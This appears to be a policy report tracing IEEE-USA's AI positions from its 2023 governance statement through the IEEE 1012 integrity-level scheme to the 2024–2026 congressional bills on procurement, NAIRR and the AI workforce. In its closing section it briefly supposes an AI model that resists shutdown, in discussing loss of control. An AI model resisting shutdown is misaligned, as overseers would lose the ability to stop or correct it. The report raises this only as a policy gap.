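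IEEE-USA also asked for ways to identify features of AI systems that make existing tests, certifications and accident investigations misleading. This matters because an audit requirement is of little value if the audits are unreliable. IEEE-USA gave no examples of such problems. A model may have been trained on the test questions, for instance, or a vendor may change the model after an auditor has approved it.

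#### Buying AI

The statement has only one line on procurement, asking for accountability and transparency in government contracts. The July letter covers it in more detail. IEEE-USA complained there that the part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation on information technology had not caught up with AI. It recommended that an agency define the problem before looking for a product, then examine how well each vendor governs its own AI. Contracts should include measurable terms, provide prompt redress when something goes wrong and require the agency's approval before any version update. Outside auditors would check the system every year under confidentiality agreements.

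Approving each update makes sense for a system that determines disability benefits, where a small change could cut off payments to thousands of people. It would be tedious to do the same for an office assistant that changes every few weeks.

#### Open models, data and errors

IEEE-USA did not take a side on open-source AI, but asked the government to assess the options and find an approach that balances the benefits of cooperation against the risk of giving people access to harmful capabilities at scale. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that wants to restrict a release has to act beforehand. The Commerce Department studied the question in 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks of open models without restricting them for the time being.

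Data provenance means where a system's data came from and what happened to it. IEEE-USA wanted the government to improve its own understanding of provenance, from collection through deployment. It also wanted guardrails against the errors of large language models and similar tools, including faulty logic and mathematics, impossible images and hurtful biases. But this item would not require companies to disclose anything. In that respect it is a retreat from the July letter and the 2021 privacy statement, which both called for compulsory transparency about training data.

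#### People

The second group of recommendations covers public understanding and the workforce. IEEE-USA wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI, how competent it is, whether it might produce disparate impacts and who is legally accountable for it. As in its earlier comments to NIST, the aim was an appropriate level of trust. For the workforce, it recommended continuing education and more students in AI-related subjects, inside and outside science and engineering. It also wanted a more predictable immigration policy, so that international students would come and stay.

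### Soft law, hard law and old law

In the third group, IEEE-USA addressed the choice between soft and hard law, which it had left open since 2017. Soft law consists of guidance, principles and standards that create expectations but that government does not directly enforce. IEEE-USA recommended it where flexibility and experimentation are valuable, but added that flexibility must not be an excuse to suspend ethical principles. It said that hard law, meaning national or local regulation and statutes, is for cases "when enforcement is prized", and that people from all sectors should help design it.

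This is a reasonable description of what each tool does well, but it is a nearly circular way of choosing between them, because it amounts to saying that government should use enforceable rules when it wants to enforce something. IEEE-USA did not sort uses of AI into the two categories. Its individual requests are a better guide, since it wanted legislation on liability and compulsory audits but left the technical content of good design to standards.

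Hard and soft law can also work together. NIST's framework is soft law, so companies don't have to follow it. But Texas passed an AI act in 2025 that gives companies a legal defense, with some protection from penalties, if they find and fix their own violations and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

IEEE-USA also advised the government to review existing law, especially the law on other complex and computer-based technologies, before writing special rules for AI. This can prevent unnecessary rules. A lender that discriminates breaks the same credit law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and a medical regulator already knows how to assess a device that might harm patients. But a government can also use a review to put off a decision, and IEEE-USA set no deadline. The advice is somewhat at odds with its call for new liability legislation,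 unless IEEE-USA believed that the review of liability law was already complete.

IEEE-USA wanted the United States to lead on international rules and to include developing countries. It sought a "comprehensive and interoperable governance scheme or entity", with best practices written into international instruments. "Entity" could mean an international AI agency, which would be a far bigger step than harmonized standards, but the statement does not describe what such a body would do.

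#### What changed from 2021

In the 2021 version, workforce came first and safe and ethical systems came last. The revision moved product safety to the top, which may simply have been a natural response to millions of people using chatbots by late 2023. Judging by NIGP's summary, the earlier version had separate items on technical expertise inside government and on vulnerabilities in AI systems, but neither has its own item in the revision. The revision also appears to add open-source systems and language models.

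Licensing is missing from the 2023 statement, and NIGP's description of the older one does not mention it either, so the July letter was the exception. A letter needs only one officer's approval, whereas the board had to adopt the November text. The board may have shared the worry about capture or failed to agree. The closest the statement comes to licensing is a sentence saying that any AI system likely to cause harm "must be properly vetted", regardless of its use. It does not specify who would do the vetting, or whether a company would have to wait for the result before selling its product.

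### How IEEE 1012 works

IEEE-USA developed the idea of vetting further in *How Should We Regulate AI?* (August 2023), a 22-page paper cited in a footnote to the sentence on vetting. In the abstract, IEEE-USA described IEEE 1012 as a source of "practical and time-tested strategies" for systems that make decisions about hiring, housing, credit and criminal justice.

The standard assigns a system an integrity level from 1 to 4. Engineers choose the level based on how bad the consequences of an error would be and how likely the system is to be in a state that contributes to that error. The level determines the minimum set of checks. At higher levels, the checks cover more operating conditions, normal and abnormal, and use more formal methods and records. The checks run alongside development so that engineers can fix a fault before they build on it.

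IEEE (2005) included this example of a scheme in the 2004 edition:

| Likelihood | Negligible consequence | Marginal consequence | Critical consequence | Catastrophic consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Probable | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Occasional | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Infrequent | 1 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

The highest likelihood level is "reasonable". Catastrophic consequences include death and extensive financial or social loss, while critical ones include permanent injury and major financial or social loss. Negligible consequences, the lowest level, include minor injury and inconvenience to the operator. IEEE has since revised the standard several times. IEEE (2025) published the current edition in August 2025. It covers whole systems and hardware as well as software, and its requirements still depend on the integrity level.

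#### A library and a jail

Suppose a public library uses AI to recommend novels. It often suggests books that readers dislike, so the likelihood is at the top of the scale, but the consequence is negligible. The system is at level 2, or at level 1 if bad suggestions are rare. The vendor's employees could check the system, preferably people who did not write the software. A regulator who adopted the scheme might ask for a short record of the tests, or might not ask for anything.

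A county might use a program to advise judges on which defendants to hold in jail before trial. If the program assesses 10,000 people a year and wrongly rates 5 percent of them as dangerous, that is 500 people, some of whom will lose their jobs or homes because a judge followed the advice. An error this common could not be called infrequent. The definitions of consequence do not mention liberty, but jailing someone by mistake is surely at least a major social loss, and therefore critical. The program is at level 4 if the likelihood is "reasonable", but the regulator could choose 4 or 3 if it is only "probable".

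That choice affects how independent the reviewers are expected to be. At level 4, the standard generally calls for a separate organization to do the checking, with its own staff and budget and the freedom to decide what to examine. For level 3, it suggests a looser arrangement in which the main contractor can choose the reviewers, who report to it, so the company that sold the program to the county might supervise its own reviewers. A vendor would therefore have good reason to argue for "probable".

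IEEE-USA had already offered a way to settle this in its 2022 comments to NIST, which put liberty in the top tier. A legislature could write that into the scheme. Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation*, a short digest of an IEEE Spectrum article on the proposal, presents this flexibility as a main advantage. Policymakers can adjust the matrix, attach legal duties to each level and require independent review only for high-risk systems.

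The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used the standard in this way before. It endorsed the 2004 edition, with some clarifications and exceptions, as an acceptable way to show that software in a nuclear plant's safety systems meets the agency's regulations. But a reactor's shutdown system operates under fairly well-defined conditions, so engineers can list most of the states it might enter and compare its behavior with a written specification. A language model may receive any text, and its developer often doesn't know whether a customer will use it to recommend novels or to assess defendants. Regulators can still use the standard to decide who should check a system and how independent they should be, but it is much less useful for estimating how often a general-purpose model will fail.

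It also fits badly with the footnoted sentence. IEEE-USA wanted potentially harmful systems vetted regardless of their use, but under IEEE 1012 the same software can be level 1 in a library and level 4 in a courthouse.

### Does IEEE have a stake in the advice?

IEEE writes and sells standards, and IEEE-USA keeps advising the government to rely on standards, including IEEE's own. In the April 2022 comments to NIST, IEEE-USA recommended IEEE 1012, and the Standards Association cited another IEEE standard, IEEE 7000, in eight of its line-by-line comments. In a later letter to the senators who had heard Altman, IEEE-USA (2023) said that IEEE had "a robust body of work" for anyone looking to regulate AI. In the July 2023 letter, IEEE-USA based its procurement advice on P3119, an IEEE standard still in development, and cited CertifAIEd, an IEEE certification program, in support of independent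 audits.

In the November statement, IEEE-USA recommends that the government give priority to standards for ethical and trustworthy AI, and require that they come from a "market-driven" process with due process, openness, consensus, balance and a right of appeal. This would help IEEE more generally, because its own process is meant to have all of these features. A specification that a few large companies wrote in private, or that a federal agency wrote alone, would not qualify.

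MyStandards' *IEEE Standard for System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2025) lists the current IEEE 1012 at $211 for 309 pages, a small expense for a serious developer. The price matters more to a defendant or a local newspaper trying to find out what checks the county's software had to pass. Training and certification could bring in more money than the documents do, and a legal requirement would increase demand for all three.

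Federal policy preferred voluntary consensus standards long before IEEE-USA had a position on AI. In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress ordered that agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical (quoted by TIA, a telecommunications industry association). OMB, the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply this rule in Circular A-119, revised effective January 27, 2016 (OMB 2016). Under the circular, agencies should minimize their use of standards unique to the government when an existing standard would meet their objective. The circular defines a consensus body by the same five features that IEEE-USA listed.

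IEEE-USA did not invent a rule for its own benefit, and the policy gives IEEE no advantage over other bodies that follow a similar process. The policy also makes sense because engineers who build systems usually know more about testing them than officials do, and companies that sell in many countries benefit from common methods. Unpaid volunteers write IEEE's standards.

However, the reply addresses only part of the objection. The circular covers which kind of standard an agency should prefer once it needs one. The agency still decides how much risk the public should bear, and the circular does not direct Congress to choose standards over statutes. A federal preference for consensus standards also makes IEEE's interest more valuable, because agencies can readily use a successful AI standard in regulations and contracts.

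In *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025), Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, argues that standards get their legitimacy from including everyone with a stake and reaching consensus, but he accepts that practice falls short. He is writing about Europe, where following an official standard can create a presumption that a product is legal. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, but a tenants' group usually cannot, so an open process may still produce a document that suits the companies.

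IEEE's disclaimers also contrast awkwardly with IEEE-USA's position on liability. In the front matter of the 2004 edition, IEEE disclaims liability for any injury or damage from relying on the standard and explains that it does not independently verify the contents. Such disclaimers are common among standards bodies and probably necessary for volunteers, but they mean that if a regulator accepts a faulty standard, the organization that wrote it will try to avoid paying for the harm.

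The objection is a good reason to check IEEE-USA's advice, but not to reject it. Legislators can set the acceptable level of risk themselves and use consensus standards for the testing methods, which is roughly how the nuclear regulator uses IEEE 1012. IEEE could also make the text of its standards free. York University reports that IEEE has already opened seven of its AI ethics and governance standards to the public, including IEEE 7000. The list does not include IEEE 1012, the standard IEEE-USA offered as a model for regulation.

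## From statements to bills in Congress, 2024 to 2026

The November 2023 governance statement appears to be the board's latest on AI. The list of positions may be out of date, however, because IEEE-USA's position statements page still had a notice in November 2025 that updates were "expected in 2023". If the IEEE rule from 2017 still applies, the governance statement expires on December 31, 2026, unless the board renews it or has set another date. Under the same rule, the privacy and democracy statements of November 2021 would have expired at the end of 2024.

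Since 2023 IEEE-USA has worked mainly through letters. Its *Public Policy Log* (2024) has 15 entries for that year, eight of them on AI. In two of the eight, IEEE-USA supported bills, in two it responded to the patent office, and in one it offered help to a federal advisory group on the workforce. In the other three, it responded to requests that followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

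### Two bills in 2024

On January 31, 2024, IEEE-USA wrote to Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, to support her plan for labeling AI-generated content. She introduced it seven weeks later as the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2024). According to PBS's *New bipartisan bill would require labeling of AI generated videos and audio*, NIST would have worked out the details, and violators would have faced civil lawsuits. The November 2023 statement has a similar division, with the duty set in law and the technical content in standards. However, a swindler who clones someone's voice will not add a label, and people used to labels may trust a fake that lacks one.

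The letter of May 7, 2024, on the PREPARED for AI Act shows how IEEE-USA turns a position statement into lobbying. Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate homeland security committee, was drafting the bill to control how federal agencies buy and use AI. IEEE-USA sent him a list of six benefits of standards, copied almost word for word from the November statement. It also reused a phrase about preventing critical failures and loss of life, but omitted "controversies" from the board's list of harms.

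In the new part of the letter, which is about expertise, IEEE-USA argued that AI is harder for federal employees to buy than the products they know, because they have to understand how a system works and how it will affect decisions. It added that requiring standards could "perhaps even eliminate" some of the risks. That is optimistic, because a standard can require an agency to test a benefits system before using it, but the agency still needs people who can understand the results.

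According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill*, the bill would have required agencies to first decide whether a planned use of AI was high-risk, focusing on the public's rights and safety. If it was, the agency would have to test the system before, during and after the purchase. The contract would have to cover data ownership, civil rights, privacy and the reporting of adverse outcomes. Agencies would also have to appoint chief AI officers and disclose how they use AI.

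IEEE-USA called the bill's requirements "the best path forward". It did not ask for yearly outside audits or agency approval of every version update, two stronger safeguards it had recommended ten months earlier, and the committee's summary mentions neither. The AI Procurement Lab also supported the bill. Its founders, Gisele Waters and Cari Miller, led the group writing IEEE's own procurement standard, P3119.

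The committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The White House budget office has imposed some similar rules by memo. Its April 2025 memo, issued under Trump, keeps the chief AI officers and requires testing before agencies deploy "high-impact" AI. A later administration can withdraw these rules much more easily than if they were law.

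### The comment on misuse

In August 2024 NIST (2024) asked for comments on a draft guide to reducing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that people could use to do serious damage. The draft, prepared by NIST's new US AI Safety Institute, gave developers voluntary advice. They should predict how people might misuse a planned model, for example to make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. They should then protect the model from theft, measure its dangerous abilities and release it only once they had the risks under control.

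IEEE-USA logged a reply on September 9, the last day for comments. The log entry gives the reply's subject but none of its recommendations, and it describes the comments as IEEE's. The comments are therefore not evidence of what IEEE-USA's board thinks about misuse.

The two organizations are easy to confuse because IEEE-USA's log also covers other parts of IEEE. In April 2024, comments to the US Agency for International Development went out on IEEE-USA letterhead but in IEEE's name. The comments described IEEE as "a globally recognized standards-setting body within IEEE", a description that fits only the Standards Association.

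NIST issued an updated draft for comment on January 15, 2025, according to Justia's listing of federal notices, *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025). Trump revoked the executive order behind the draft five days later.

### The priority lists of 2023 and 2025

IEEE-USA's lists of priorities for Congress are a better guide to what it kept after the change of administration. This table compares the AI entry in its *Public Policy Priority Issues* (2023) with its 2025 entry, which was still on its website in March 2026.

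| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening promise | Coordinated federal policies, and the "transparency and information" people need to make informed decisions about AI | Same policies and informed decisions, but no mention of transparency |
| Workforce | Well-qualified people for government, industry and universities | Unchanged |
| Research | Enough to keep the US in the lead | Unchanged |
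| Regulation | Effective federal regulation and guidance that protects the public and fosters a robust industry | Unchanged |
| Government use | Responsible adoption to increase efficiency, with accountability | Unchanged |
| Standards | Use of privacy and ethics standards | Unchanged |
| Disparate impacts | Mitigation, including of bias and privacy infringement | Unchanged |
| Understanding | What is possible, planned and hype, for five named groups | Same, without naming the groups |
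| Platform data | Public access to anonymized data from large platforms | Unchanged |
| Personal privacy | Listed under communications | Moved to the AI entry |
| Cybersecurity | Listed under communications | Moved to the AI entry |

The new administration gave IEEE-USA a reason to drop the lines on regulation and disparate impacts. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. IEEE-USA kept both lines, but this is weak evidence of defiance, because it copied most of the entry unchanged and may have settled the list before the order came out.

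The line on disparate impacts is also loosely worded. A company that leaks all its customers' medical records infringes their privacy without treating any group worse than another. IEEE-USA seems to have used the term for harm to individuals in general.

The omission of the word "transparency" has little significance. IEEE-USA was cutting the whole document from nine subject headings to six, and its November 2023 statement still called for transparency in how AI makes decisions.

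### NAIRR and the CREATE AI Act

Since 2024, IEEE-USA's most persistent request to Congress on AI has been for shared computing power. Studying a large model takes far more computing power than most university departments own. For example, running 64 advanced chips for 30 days uses 46,080 chip-hours, which would cost about $138,000 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to solve this problem with a federal pool of computing power, data and software. Researchers whose proposals are accepted get time on a government supercomputer or a company's cloud service. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress set up a task force to plan the pool. IEEE-USA commented on the task force's interim report in June 2022. The final report, in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation opened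 a much smaller pilot, which relied partly on computing that companies donated.

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law, so it would no longer depend on an agency's willingness to run a pilot. Congress would still have to appropriate money for it separately. Committees in both chambers had passed an earlier version by November 2024, according to the *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), published by SIIA, a software industry association. That version expired, as did the PREPARED for AI Act, and House members reintroduced it in 2025 as H.R. 2385.

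IEEE members also asked Congress for the CREATE AI Act in person. One of them describes a 2025 visit in IEEE Spectrum's *Record Number of Members Visit U.S. Congress to Talk Tech Policy* (2025). The group asked for the act along with steady funding for NIST, NASA and the National Science Foundation, and more visas for highly skilled immigrants.

### The letter of June 23, 2026

The House Science Committee took up the act in June 2026. Two days before the vote, IEEE-USA (2026) urged the committee to pass it, in a letter signed by Nils Smith, its vice president for government relations. IEEE-USA argued that computing power and good data cost too much for smaller companies and for public universities and colleges. It said access to the shared pool would let these institutions give people the practical training they need in a changing economy and would make American students and entrepreneurs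 more competitive.

This is a good argument, although IEEE-USA exaggerated when it wrote that the bill would give significantly expanded access to "all researchers and students". The pool will be finite, so some applicants will be turned away. How many depends on the pool's budget. IEEE-USA did not suggest one in the letter, though in 2018 it had at least put a figure on its main funding request.

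The argument from competition with China is weaker. IEEE-USA quoted China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which commits the country "to build first-mover advantage". That plan is as old as IEEE-USA's first AI statement, so it is weak evidence about the competition in 2026. The bill would also affect that competition slowly and indirectly. A student who learns on NAIRR may later strengthen an American company, but a pool shared among thousands of researchers could not train a model to rival the best commercial ones.

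The June letter does not connect access to computing power with outside testing of AI systems, which would have been a better argument for IEEE-USA to make. In the 2024 group letter, the signatories wrote that researchers need computing power to analyze new models and understand their risks. IEEE-USA had wanted outsiders to be able to test AI systems since 2018, but people who cannot afford to run a large model can do little with permission to test it.

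IEEE-USA also "fully" supported the *Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2026), which House members had introduced five days earlier. The bill's official purpose is to help build multidisciplinary teams that can develop safe and trustworthy AI. The National Science Foundation would support fellowships and training, and NIST would describe the knowledge and skills that AI jobs require. IEEE-USA gave the bill one paragraph, which argued that the country needs both research funding and people who can build, evaluate and govern trustworthy systems.

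### Ten bills and no House vote

The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee passed both bills on June 25, 2026, in a package of ten that also included a bill to put NIST's AI center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) identifies that bill's sponsor as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

None of the ten bills would do much to regulate private companies. The committee used the word "voluntary" in its summaries of six, and the other four deal with research resources, education and training. The center would evaluate security risks from AI, but the bill would prohibit it from writing or enforcing rules.

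Three of the bills touch on older IEEE-USA requests that the June letter leaves out:

- A new Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act would have NIST research ways to detect AI-generated content and develop voluntary standards for labeling it. The committee's summary does not mention the compulsory labels or lawsuits of the 2024 bill that IEEE-USA backed.
- The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would create a voluntary program for reporting faults in AI systems. IEEE-USA had wanted legal protection for outsiders who look for such faults, which is also absent from the summary.
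- The READ AI Models Act would have NIST develop templates for documenting models, but companies could ignore them. In its 2021 privacy statement, IEEE-USA wanted compulsory transparency about training data for critical uses.

Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, welcomed the vote but complained in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026) that Republicans had defeated or blocked several Democratic proposals, including one on the role of community colleges. In 2018, IEEE-USA had wanted a large role for community colleges, but it did not name them in the June letter.

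Lofgren hoped the full House would vote on the bills before the end of the Congress. In September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Three days later, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the November elections.

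As of early December 2026, the full House does not appear to have voted on either the CREATE AI Act or the Workforce for AI Trust Act. Both bills would also need to pass the Senate, and both will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them, as they have already done once with the CREATE AI Act.

### State laws, pauses and loss of control

IEEE-USA has no known position on whether federal law should override state AI laws, whether developers should pause work on advanced AI, or what to do about the risk that humans lose control of it. The lack of a known position is not evidence of support or opposition.

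Congress has been divided for some time over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, later proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In its November 2023 statement, IEEE-USA accepted that hard law could be made "at the national or local level", but it did not say which should prevail in a conflict. Its priority lists promise "coordinated federal policies", but this does not settle the matter either, since federal agencies can coordinate with each other while the states keep their own laws.

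The board did not mention a pause in AI training in that statement, though the proposal was already familiar. In March 2023, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

The 2023 statement does not directly address loss of control over AI. In the closest passage, IEEE-USA wanted people to know whether AI systems "might constrain the autonomy of users", which concerns a person's freedom to choose rather than an operator's ability to stop a machine. Its demand for proper vetting of any system likely to cause harm could in principle cover a model that resists shutdown. In 2017, Clifford Lau dismissed fears of an AI takeover, but his view as one committee member does not commit the board.
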